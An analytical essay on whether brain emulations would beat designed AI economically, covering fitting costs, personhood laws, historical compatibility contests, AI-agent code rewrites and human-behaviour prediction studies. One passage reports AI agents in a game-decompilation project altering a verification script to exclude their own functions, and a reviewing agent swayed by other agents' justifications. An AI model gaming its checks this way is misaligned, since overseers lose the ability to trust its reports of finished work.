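Suppose fitting a designed dispatcher to one delivery firm costs $100,000 more than training an em dispatcher there. If the firm gets 20,000 hours of work before changes in its routes, software and customers make the fitting obsolete, the fitting adds $5 an hour. Selling the same dispatcher to other firms would not reduce this amount. But a designed system that picked up the firm's habits on the job, as a new employee does, might have no extra local cost. F then depends on how quickly each kind of mind learns a new workplace, and designed systems could differ greatly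 in this.

### Altered emulations and brain-derived AI

An employer who could run an emulation might also be able to edit it, and might remove the human traits that suited it to an economy built around human minds. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raised this possibility in *Book Review* (2016). Hanson had suggested that emulations might suppress their sexuality. Alexander added that they might be given simulated stimulants that act only on chosen parts of the brain, and that bosses might control their workers' reward centres. Engineers could try each change on thousands of copies and restore any damaged copy from a backup.

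The forum thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that an economy of emulated people would never get going. It describes an imagined figure, "The Boss", who wants high output, complete focus and no stoppages caused by regulators or protesters. To get these, The Boss alters emulations until they no longer count as emulations. The argument depends on what the thread calls malleability, roughly how far engineers can change an emulation while keeping it useful.

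Caplan expects employers to copy the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics with little personal life, so his version doesn't require editing their minds. That would change much of the society Hanson describes, but it weakens the argument about fit less, because such people already hold jobs and their colleagues know what to expect of them.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied to the argument about editing. He thinks many traits that look wasteful are useful at work. Breaks make workers more productive, and not mainly by motivating them. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the task in front of them often lose out to those who also build relationships. Since these traits helped our ancestors compete, he expects employers to repair and repurpose them more often than remove them.

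A reader of Hanson's post on human-like software offered a good test case, a help-line em that understands a caller's anger but never takes offence. Employers would surely want one, but they could have it only if a brain can recognise anger without the machinery that makes it feel hurt. Nobody knows enough about brains to say whether it can.

In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), an exchange on a mailing list, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that brains do divide into useful parts, since a few hundred electrodes and some software can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. Hanson answered that this one case does not show brains to be more modular than most software. He compared editing a brain to editing old financial programs when the source code is lost and only the machine code survives. Bypassing the last steps in moving an arm is also very different from the edits employers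 would want, such as removing boredom without harming curiosity.

Yet employers might not need dramatic edits. A reader of Hanson's reply to Alexander pointed out that an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing could take over an industry, because every employer would copy it. In the model, that edit would cut the running cost from $2 to $1.80 an hour and save $200 million over a billion hours, which would pay for a lot of research. A long series of such edits might change the em's personality, even if a single one left it intact. Employers would have a reason to stop only when the next edit lost more value in fit than it saved in computing.

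Brain-derived AI, which Eth calls "neuromorphic" AI, need not start from a finished emulation. Eth points out that it requires a better conceptual understanding of the brain than emulation does, but less detail and presumably less hardware. Research towards emulation often advances brain-derived AI too, so brain-derived AI could arrive before emulation.

Brain-derived AI could also cost less than both alternatives. Suppose it costs $1.20 an hour to run and needs $500 million of extra fitting. Over a billion hours, its full cost is $1.70 an hour, compared with $2 for an emulation and $11 for other designed AI. This assumes that a partly human mind keeps most of the human fit, which is doubtful. Eth follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in arguing that partly brain-like AI may be the least safe of the three, since it would be as messy as a brain without a brain's built-in compassion. Fit could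 suffer similarly, because a colleague whose reactions were almost human might be harder to predict than either a person or an ordinary program. If that raised the extra fitting cost to $5 billion, brain-derived AI would cost $6.20 an hour, more than the emulation.

If brain-derived AI won, emulations in the strict sense would still have lost, but Hanson could claim to be partly right, because he predicts that human-like software is as likely as its known competitors to have winning descendants.

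### Minds larger than one brain

Firms have divided work into jobs small enough for one human mind to handle. Trammell argues that slow communication between brains limits joint work, because it is hard to divide a big project among people who only faintly understand their own part in it. Artificial minds could be made larger, so a firm might use one integrated mind four times the size instead of four employees. Eth also expects designed AI to have a higher ceiling than emulations, because the brain's architecture constrains any copy of it. Hanson partly concedes the point, giving artificial code the advantage wherever work needs fast, precise communication over a scope larger than a brain.

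If four em analysts each spent a quarter of their time explaining their work to one another, each would do three hours of useful work for every four hours it ran. An em that costs $2 an hour to run would then cost about $2.67 per hour of useful work.

Ems could reduce this loss. In Hanson's scenario, one em conceives a design and then splits into many copies that carry it out, each starting with the whole plan in mind. The copies become less alike as they learn different things, so splitting helps most on short projects. Managers also run faster than their staff, which helps them coordinate larger organisations.

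A very large mind would also fit existing firms badly. Many firms require one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it, because the second person may catch a mistake or refuse to go along with a fraud. A single mind that did both jobs would remove this safeguard, and the firm would have to design another. Larger minds might therefore lower running costs while raising fitting costs, and they would do best in firms organised around them from the start.

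### Whether the law would treat emulations as people

Some American states have already passed laws that could deny emulations the legal standing of the people they copy. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, reports that Idaho passed the first in 2022, denying personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four such laws, including ones in North Dakota and Tennessee. It also describes bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would bar AI from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

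Ohio's bill defines AI to include any software capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions. Legislators presumably had chatbots in mind, but an emulation would be hard to exclude from that definition. Under such a law, an emulated nurse and a designed AI nurse would both need a human to sign for controlled drugs. The emulation would lose that part of its institutional fit, which would lower F.

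Full legal standing would make emulations more expensive to run, because they would have rights to pay, rest and continued existence. Mark Bahner, commenting on another Econlib post (2016), saw no economic case for emulating brains, because he thought the first thing an emulation would do is demand to be treated like other people. The Boss in the forum thread prefers workers without personhood for the same reason.

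Pay may be the smallest of these costs. As Alexander summarises Hanson's view, employers would gain little from enslaving ems, because free ems are more productive and would work for subsistence wages, which for an em means the rent on its hardware. A right to continued existence looks more expensive, since many of Hanson's ems are copies made for one short task. But an em retired at a thousandth of normal speed would need only about a thousandth of the hardware. If an em costs $2 an hour to run at normal speed, a retired one would cost about a fifth of a cent an hour, although the total would grow with every copy.

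Legislatures could also choose something between these extremes. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that digital minds may differ too much from people for current human norms to apply unchanged. One vote per person, for instance, would reward whoever made the most copies. Legislatures can also repeal the current state laws, which The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises as premature and too categorical. An emulation that remembered being somebody's mother might well change some votes. Even so, emulations would probably begin without the legal standing of the people they copied.

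### If designed AI arrives first

Hanson's argument holds only if the economy still suits human minds when emulations arrive. If designed AI comes first and the economy adapts to it, emulations will be suited to an economy that is disappearing.

Alexander argued in 2016 that designed AI would probably come before brain emulations, because engineers usually build something new before they can copy biology. They made combustion engines without first making artificial muscle, and the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings. He also thought Hanson applied a double standard, setting aside large surveys of AI researchers while accepting the hopes of a few futurists about brain scanning. Ten years later, Belkin wrote that digital intelligence had come from machine learning rather than brain measurement.

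The order in which designed AI and emulations arrive matters even if nothing else in the economy changes, because money already spent on fitting is gone. Suppose a hospital group fits designed AI to its wards when the only alternative is a human manager at $40 an hour. The AI's full cost, including fitting, is $11 an hour, so this is clearly worthwhile. Emulations later become available at $2 an hour. They would be cheaper if the group were starting from scratch, but the system it has already fitted costs only $1 an hour to run, so it has no reason to switch. Emulations get another chance when the system's code has rotted and it needs refitting. Faster code rot would therefore help emulations by making the group face this choice more often.

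Adaptation makes things harder still for a latecomer, because each kind of code tends to cluster with its own kind. To put that into the model, let h be the share of connected tasks that human or emulated brains still do. Suppose that fitting designed AI costs $10 billion when h is 1 and nothing when h is 0, and that the reverse is true of emulations. The extra fitting cost of designed AI is then

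F = $10 billion × (2h − 1).

If brains do 90 per cent of the connected work, F is $8 billion. At 50 per cent it is zero, and at 20 per cent it is minus $6 billion, because emulations then fit worse than designed AI. If emulations cost $2 an hour to run and designed AI costs $1, then over a billion hours of work emulations are cheaper overall only while brains do more than 55 per cent of the connected tasks. Real fitting costs would not change along a straight line, but an advantage that depends on compatible neighbours can reverse when those neighbours are replaced.

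Emulations might not keep a lead for long even if they came first. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, says emulation is not a stable resting point. Eth points out that for Hanson's economy to appear, emulations must become possible, then cheaper than human labour in most jobs, and the economy must then settle into a new equilibrium. All this must happen before anybody builds another kind of AI, although emulations would themselves be working on that. By Alexander's account, Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two on the calendar, though that would be a long time for ems. With the economy doubling every month, it would double 12 to 24 times in that period, which would take 180 to 360 years at today's rate of about one doubling every fifteen years.

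According to Hanson, arguments that human-like software is bound to become obsolete often apply equally to familiar software. He noticed this when he polled his Twitter followers in 2017. Most of those who expected human-like software to lose expected it to lose to wholly new kinds of software. When he asked about a contest with the kinds that people write now, only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly. He concluded that people were expressing a general belief that the future will be very different, rather than identifying a weakness peculiar to brains.

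His point weakens the objection from order of arrival more than it may seem to. "Designed AI" is a large category, and being first helps a particular design more than the category as a whole. Tools and rules that suit the language models of the 2020s may suit the designed AI of the 2060s no better than they suit an emulation. Language models also got much of their fit from human writing. If the world described in that writing is disappearing, that fit loses its value too, and developers must pay to renew it.

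Emulations would also not necessarily be adapted to the past, because an emulation copies a person as they are on the day of the scan. A ward manager scanned in 2070 would know how to work with designed AI after a career in hospitals full of it. But traits that people do not learn, such as the size of working memory and the need for sleep, cannot adapt as easily.

This defence works only while people still do the jobs. If designed AI had taken over ward management by 2050, nobody scanned in 2070 would have the experience that an employer wanted to copy. Emulations would have general human abilities but would need training like any other newcomer. Hanson observes that when a new category first appears, little has been invested in matching other systems to it. This would then count against emulations, since few people would have built anything for human managers in twenty years.

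The three kinds of fit would probably fade at different times. Interface fit could last a long time, because designed AI trained on language gives firms a reason to keep working in language, and emulations could read the same instructions. Behavioural fit should last wherever customers, patients or voters are still human, whoever does the work. Institutional fit looks the most vulnerable, because once job roles, approvals and liability rules are written for workers that can run as a thousand copies and have no career to protect, the habits an emulation keeps from a particular nurse would give it little advantage.

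## Past contests between compatibility and new design

Engineers have often had to choose between keeping a new product compatible with what customers already own and starting again with a cleaner design. Some past contests between the two approaches, in computing, factories and typing, give an idea of how much compatibility is worth and how long its value lasts.

### IBM's emulation of its own older computer

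In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that would all run the same programs. The journalist T. A. Wise, writing in *Fortune* in 1966, put the project's cost at $5 billion, more than IBM's 1964 revenue of about $3.2 billion. The design broke with IBM's earlier machines. The most popular of these, the 1401 of 1959, handled decimal characters in fields of any length, while System/360 was organised around eight-bit bytes, and neither could run the other's programs.

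By the mid-1960s customers had roughly 10,000 IBM 1401s and years of payroll and billing programs written for those machines. Honeywell was already pursuing these customers with the H-200, a faster machine announced in December 1963 that came with a program called Liberator for converting 1401 software. Honeywell received hundreds of orders within weeks of the announcement.

IBM responded with a *compatibility layer*, which is hardware or software that lets a new system use what people made for an old one. Most System/360 machines carried out each instruction as a sequence of more basic steps, called microcode, stored in a special memory. IBM's engineers added a second set of microcode that let the same circuits carry out 1401 instructions, and they called the result an emulator. With it, a System/360 Model 30 could run 1401 programs unchanged, and faster than a 1401 had. IBM's revenue reached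 $7.5 billion in 1970, and its mainframes today can still run many programs written for System/360.

This is close to Hanson's comparison of brain emulation with moving an old program to a new computer. The old programs were worth keeping because businesses had organised their work around them, and emulation let businesses keep running them without working out exactly what they did. But an emulated 1401 program could use little of what the new machine offered, so customers wrote their new programs for System/360 itself. The emulator gave most of them time to make the change. Unlike brain researchers, IBM had designed the machine it was emulating, so it knew what every instruction was supposed to do.

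The episode also suggests that newly designed AI could compete with emulations. System/360 was a new design, and it won over the owners of older machines by adding a layer that could run their programs. Training on human writing gives a language model a similar kind of compatibility with people, although nobody can list everything that compatibility has to cover.

### Itanium and the extended x86

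Itanium also had a compatibility layer, but a poor one. Intel and Hewlett-Packard (HP) began developing the 64-bit processor in 1994 to succeed x86, the chip family that Intel had started in 1978 and that ran most personal computers. While a program is running, an ordinary processor works out which instructions it can carry out at the same time. Itanium left most of that to the compiler, which had to plan it in advance. The designers hoped this would make the chip simpler and faster.

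In 1997 the research firm IDC forecast that servers using Intel's new processor design, later named Itanium, would bring in $38 billion a year by 2001. The first Itanium arrived in 2001, years late. Compilers struggled to find enough instructions to run at the same time, and the chip ran existing x86 programs much more slowly than ordinary x86 chips did. Sales never came close to the forecast.

AMD, Intel's smaller rival, extended x86 to 64 bits instead. Its Opteron, released in April 2003, ran old 32-bit programs at full speed, and customers could move to 64-bit software one program at a time. Intel announced its own compatible version less than a year later. In 2006, Itanium's backers promised to invest $10 billion in it by 2010. HP also agreed to pay Intel about $690 million to keep making the chips until 2017, according to court documents released later. Intel shipped the last ones in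 2021.

This case supports Hanson more directly than the other historical cases do. A new design with large companies behind it lost to an old one that its owners had patched for 25 years. Compatibility had also become less of a burden. Since the mid-1990s, x86 chips had translated old instructions into simpler internal steps, and the translation circuits took up a shrinking part of each chip. An emulation would also carry features it doesn't need, such as brain functions that its job never uses, and cheap computing would make these less of a burden.

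But Itanium was also late, expensive and hard to program, and Opteron was a good processor even for new software. Customers with no x86 software might still have chosen Opteron. Nobody can tell from this one contest how much compatibility contributed to the result.

In 2020 Apple began replacing the x86 chips in its Mac computers with its own designs, which used a different instruction set, ARM. The new chips were fast and used much less power, and a program called Rosetta 2 translated existing x86 software well enough that many users hardly noticed. With a clear advantage and a good compatibility layer, the new design replaced the old one across the range in about three years, by 2023. In 2025 Apple announced that it would withdraw most of Rosetta after two more versions of the Mac's operating system. However, Apple controlled both the computers and their operating system, whereas no single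 company controls the hospitals, courts and language that newly designed AI would have to work with.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Compatibility can help a new technology get adopted but then limit its benefits. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how this happened with electric power in American factories.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts through the building. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the floors and crowded the machines near the shafts, and much of the system had to keep turning even when only a few machines were in use. When electricity came, many owners put a large motor where the engine had been, or used several motors to drive shorter shafts. This "group drive" fitted the existing building and saved some fuel.

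Giving each machine its own motor brought much larger gains. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop or move one without disturbing the rest. But owners had little reason to abandon old plants that still worked, so the change went furthest in industries that were building new ones.

The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. According to David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and just over half in the early 1920s. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in 1919–29 than in 1909–19, and David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the increase.

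An emulation that took over a payroll clerk's job would be useful from the first day, like an electric motor that replaced a factory's steam engine. But the larger gains from emulations, such as running a thousand copies of the clerk during the last week of the tax year, would require the firm to reorganise its work. So would the larger gains from designed AI. If a firm is reorganising anyway, an emulation's fit with the old arrangement is worth much less.

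The productivity gains of the 1920s came about forty years after the first power stations, partly because old factories wear out slowly. Hanson's em economy would not face that delay. If it doubled every month, then after seven months everything that existed at the start would make up less than 1 per cent of the total (1/2⁷ is about 0.8 per cent). Almost everything would be new, and firms could build it for whatever kind of mind was cheapest. Old buildings and machines would therefore protect emulations very little. Any lasting protection would have to come from conventions that people carry over into new things.

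### The QWERTY dispute

Remington began selling typewriters with an early version of the QWERTY layout in the 1870s. Typewriters have almost disappeared, and hardly any keyboard now in use is more than a few decades old, yet most English-language keyboards still use QWERTY.

Paul David explained the survival of the QWERTY keyboard in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the layout that employers had, and employers bought the layout that typists knew, so each new user made QWERTY more attractive to the next. Retraining was expensive and hard to reverse. He used the case to illustrate *path dependence*, in which an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on the merits of the options. He also thought typists were locked in to a worse design. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1936, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s reportedly found that its greater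 speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's tests had compared the groups of typists unfairly and that Dvorak had apparently run the tests himself. They gave more weight to a 1956 study by Earle Strong for the US government's General Services Administration. In that study, ten experienced typists retrained on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to regain their old speed. When they and a group that had stayed with QWERTY then trained further, the QWERTY group improved more. Dvorak's supporters have questioned Strong's neutrality. Other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed gave Dvorak's layout an advantage of only a few per cent.

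Whether switching makes sense depends heavily on those figures. If retraining takes 100 hours and the new layout is 5 per cent faster, a typist breaks even after 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work. Someone who types for an hour a day would need more than five years. On these numbers, staying with QWERTY is a reasonable decision rather than a trap. Liebowitz and Margolis add that if a better standard offered large gains, somebody could profit by helping people to switch, for example by subsidising their training.

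Hanson's claim does not depend on who is right about Dvorak, since both accounts explain how a convention can outlast the machines it was designed for. It is harder to show that a lasting convention favours the older technology. QWERTY preserved the value of typists' skills, but computers and phones adopted the layout too, so it did not protect typewriters. Designed AI could likewise learn to use English and contract law, so these favour emulations only to the extent that they are harder for designed AI to learn.

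### Hanson's rule for when old technologies last

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that an old technology keeps a large share of uses when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies from use to use. Asphalt carries far more traffic than gravel, and air conditioning has mostly replaced thick walls and fans in rich, hot places, yet people still walk, build with wood and buy paper books. Variety within each technology also helps the old one, because some version of it will probably suit a given job better than anything new.

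Hanson states the rule in words, but a simple formula captures it. Suppose the new technology's advantage follows a bell curve across uses, with average m and standard deviation s, and that each user picks whichever technology is better for them. The old technology then keeps a share

Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If m is half of s, the old technology keeps about 31 per cent of uses. If the two are equal it keeps 16 per cent, and if m is twice s it keeps only about 2 per cent.

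The rule fits the factories well. Individual motors were worth far more in new buildings than in old ones, so shafts and belts stayed in use for decades in the old ones. The rule also helps explain Itanium's long decline. The chip had no advantage for most buyers, but some of HP's customers ran important systems that depended on it, and they kept a small market going for years. IBM's emulator made System/360's advantage more even across customers. Without it, customers with a lot of 1401 software would have lost by switching, and many would have held out.

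QWERTY fits the rule less well because the rule treats each use as a separate choice, whereas the best keyboard for one typist depends on what everybody else uses. When choices are linked, a population can settle almost entirely on one option even if the alternatives are about as good. Hanson's own idea that brain code and artificial code each tend to cluster implies similar links, so emulations could keep a much larger or much smaller share of work than the formula gives.

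Hanson applies the rule to minds. Artificial hardware improves quickly and brains hardly at all, which gives computers a growing advantage that is much the same for every task. Computers might therefore displace people almost everywhere, however varied the tasks are. Emulations would remove this advantage because they would run on the same hardware as other software. Since mental tasks and software vary greatly, Hanson expects emulations to keep many jobs for a long time, and even to take back jobs that people had recently lost to computers. In the same post, he gave an 80 per cent chance that *The Age of Em* would be a useful guide.

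The second step works only if emulations need roughly as much hardware as designed AI, or if computing is so cheap that the extra hardware costs little. Otherwise designed AI again has an advantage in every task.

Hanson also notes that technologies that take over almost completely tend to come from one or a few key innovations, while varied and complex ones build up from many small improvements. He expected AI to improve in the second way and called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find an insight that quickly gave it an AI better at nearly everything. No team has done so. But language models get their many abilities from a shared training method, which looks more like asphalt than he expected because it tends to raise the average advantage across all tasks at once.

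A reader of the post objected on different grounds, noting that bank clerks maintain social relationships with customers and cash machines do not. A cash machine would have failed any test of how well its behaviour fitted the clerk's job, but customers accepted it because it was quick and available at night. The variation Hanson relies on can shrink when people decide they no longer need what the old technology did best.

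These contests cannot show how often compatibility wins. They are famous partly because their outcomes were surprising or made a good lesson, and a defender of clean designs could instead cite the motor car's replacement of the horse. A fair count would have to list every such contest in some industry and period before looking at who won. Hanson's rule is also easy to apply in hindsight, when anyone can describe a surviving technology as one with varied uses. Using it to predict the fate of emulations would require estimates of m and s in advance, which nobody has. The cases are better evidence about mechanisms. They show that customers will pay for compatibility, that a good enough compatibility layer can provide it for a new design, and that its value can collapse when people rebuild whatever the old technology was compatible with.

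### What AI agents have done to the cost of rewriting software

All of these contests took place when people had to do the work of converting from the old system to the new. In software, this took so much work that avoiding rewrites became a rule of thumb. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls the programmer Joel Spolsky's warning in 2000 that rewriting a program from scratch was the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. Hanson's comparison of human minds with legacy software also relies on rewriting being this much work.

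In 2026 the cost fell sharply because companies began giving the work to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, edit files and carry out long tasks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest examples. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that automatically prevents many memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

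Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the resulting changes, looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner mostly read their output, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. The new version passed Bun's entire test suite on every platform after 11 days. At Anthropic's list prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original.

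Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would have cost $750,000, so the agents cut the cost by a factor of four to five, but the time by a factor of more than thirty. Time was the main obstacle, because Bun could not go a year without new features and security fixes. Sumner says that without AI the team would have kept the old code and continued fixing its bugs one by one.

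GitHub, which Microsoft owns, did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000. The engineer Stephen Toub led the work, and colleagues reviewed it and built the connections to other software, but no human read all of the new code. The team replaced the old program in stages, through 128 sets of changes, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that it kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents.

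Hobbyists face a harder version of the problem when they rebuild the source code of a commercial video game, because they have only the finished program. Maurice Heumann used AI agents to reconstruct most of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) in three months. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 99 per cent of its functions are present and 83 per cent match the original byte for byte. Volunteers began a similar project for *Super Smash Bros. Melee* in July 2020. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали* reports that they finished it after six years with the help of language models. One developer said that OpenAI's Astra model had solved in a day problems that specialists had worked on for months.

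| Project | Size | Time | AI cost at list prices | Human supervision | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer | Existing test suite |
| Copilot runtime | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | One lead engineer, with colleagues reviewing | Automated tests and human review |
| *Modern Warfare 2* | 99% of the game's functions | Three months | $200,000–$250,000 | One developer directing up to 17 agents | Byte-for-byte comparison |

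Heumann paid much less than the table suggests, since flat-rate subscriptions would cover the same work for about €1,200. Companies and hobbyists publicise the rewrites that succeed, so the table gives little indication of how many others people have abandoned. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* reports that Cisco has announced a larger plan, to rework 98 per cent of its old code within 24 months.

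These projects weaken one advantage of established systems. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that projects used to be locked into their programming languages and increasingly are not. If a hospital's records system is awkward for designed AI to use, AI agents may soon be able to rebuild it in weeks, which would lower the cost of fitting the AI to the hospital. Cheap rewriting would also reduce the cost of code rot, whether or not AI-written code decays faster than other code.

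But the agents kept compatibility where users would notice if it were lost. Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a direct translation of the Zig, with the same architecture and behaviour, so that programs written for Bun would still work. The agents made it cheap to replace the inside of a system while everything around it stayed the same.

### Why fit with people is harder to test

Bun was a favourable case because its tests defined success unusually well. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions, and a full run on one platform made nearly 1.4 million checks. The port still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

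Heumann's project began without such a check, and Tom's Hardware reports that checking the code was harder than producing it. For the first month the agents wrote very readable code that was wrong in many places, with some of the game's logic missing and some invented. A reviewing agent approved it, partly because the other agents' comments justifying their changes swayed it. Heumann then added a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original program. The agents tried to cheat by altering the script to leave out their own functions, so he had to protect it too. After that, even cheaper models that had previously produced very bad results became useful.

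The situation with a designed ward manager would resemble that first month. Its emails to families might read well, and another AI might approve of them, but there would be no original to compare them with. The human manager's reply to the same family on the same day would be only one of many acceptable replies. An employer can track complaints, staff turnover and appraisals, but these arrive late and have many other causes. A system trained to improve such measures might also learn to discourage complaints, much as Heumann's agents targeted the script.

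Even an exact test can fail to measure what people care about. Luke Street, who ran a website that tracked projects to rebuild old games, closed its public index and leaderboard in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* explains that unguided models can write code that compiles to exactly the right machine code but would never be mistaken for the original developers' work. GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* reports that Street told users the projects existed mainly for research. The percentage on the leaderboard had been a good sign of understanding only while a person had to understand the code to raise it.

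Users can also come to depend on behaviour that nobody intended. The studio Hyper Hippo rewrote its game *AdVenture Capitalist* in 2022, before AI agents could do such work. Alexandre Denault, who oversees the studio's technology, says in *It was like playing whack-a-mole* (PocketGamer.biz) that the source code showed what the game did but not why, and that some of the people who knew why had left. Players had become so used to certain seven-year-old bugs that fixing them felt like breaking the game. The same can happen on a hospital ward. If nurses know that their manager always publishes the rota late, they arrange their childcare around it, and a new manager who publishes it early but then changes it may cause more trouble.

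*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* urges similar caution about software. It says that expecting a few engineers with AI to modernise systems of several million lines in months is dangerously naive, and that boards in government and finance would very much like to believe it possible. Microsoft's stated ambition to have one engineer rewrite a million lines in a month prompted the article. The Bun port went faster than that. But a benefits system whose rules have changed every year since the 1980s may have no test suite like Bun's, and somebody would have to find out what the system is supposed to do before an agent could reproduce it.

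Experience on the job can partly replace a test, and copying a system lets it accumulate experience faster. If a system works n shifts without a serious failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a designed ward manager fails less than once in 10,000 shifts would take about 30,000 shifts without a serious failure. At one shift a day, this would take 82 years on one ward, or a month on 1,000 wards using copies of the system. But the hospitals would have to use the system on real patients before they had this evidence, and the result would cover only failures that somebody noticed.

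The three kinds of fit differ in how testable they are. Interface fit is closest to the software cases, because a hospital can check automatically whether a system has filled in a form correctly or ordered the right stock. Institutional fit is partly testable. A program can verify that a registered nurse signed for a controlled drug, but a tribunal decides whether a manager took "reasonable" care, usually long afterwards. Behavioural fit has no equivalent of Bun's test suite, so easy rewriting does the least to help a new design achieve it.

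## Experiments on human likeness, human interfaces and code rot

Employers have no test suite for behavioural fit, but researchers have built partial substitutes that measure how well AI predicts human choices, whether it can operate software made for people, and what happens to its programs as it keeps extending them. No experiment can include a brain emulation yet, so researchers use people as the comparison instead.

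### Predicting human choices

Centaur is the best-known attempt to teach a language model how people choose. Marcel Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, and *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained it further on a narrower dataset, called Psych-101. *Centaur* (2024) reports that Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out each experiment in words, including what the participant had seen and chosen so far, and trained the model to predict the next choice.

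The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. The score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made, so a lower score is better. In the version that *Nature* published in July 2025, Centaur scored 0.44, models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a 64 per cent chance (e^−0.44), compared with 57 per cent for the psychologists' models and 56 per cent for plain Llama.

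After training on text alone, Llama could therefore predict people's behaviour almost as well as the specialist models. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure or moved to a new kind of problem.

Later work suggests that predicting these choices may not require such a large model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a method called GeCCo, in which an ordinary language model reads examples of people's choices and writes a program to predict them. The programs are simple enough for people to interpret, and they matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handmade models. This suggests that the choices may depend on a fairly small number of features of the mind. Hanson's argument is strongest if thousands of features matter. But psychologists design laboratory tasks to isolate one or two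 features at a time, and real jobs, such as a ward manager's, haven't been simplified in that way.

Critics have found ways in which Centaur differs from people. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give one fixed answer. Centaur often went on predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, so it seems to have relied partly on patterns in the earlier answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that similar behaviour implies similar mental processes, and argues that anyone judging a fine-tuned model should first closely examine its training data.

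An employer may not care whether an AI's mental processes are human, but the 256 digits could matter. Hospitals use handover sheets and second signatures because staff forget and misread things in familiar ways. An AI that never forgets a number but sometimes overlooks a changed instruction would need different safeguards, and designing them is part of its fitting cost.

### Reproducing one person

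Predicting what people tend to do is easier than reproducing a particular person. Researchers try to reproduce individuals with *digital twins*. In this field, these are usually language models that take one person's answers to many questions and predict how that person would answer new ones.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The researchers made a "twin" of each person by putting the transcript, roughly 6,500 words long, directly into a language model's prompt. In the first version of their study, from 2024, the twins gave the same answers as their human counterparts to 69 per cent of questions from a long-running social survey. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the twins were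 about 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves (69/81). Twins given only a few facts, such as age, sex, race and political outlook, reached 71 per cent on the same scale, so the interviews closed about half of the remaining gap.

The twins were much better at reproducing group averages. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with both the people and their twins, and the average effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

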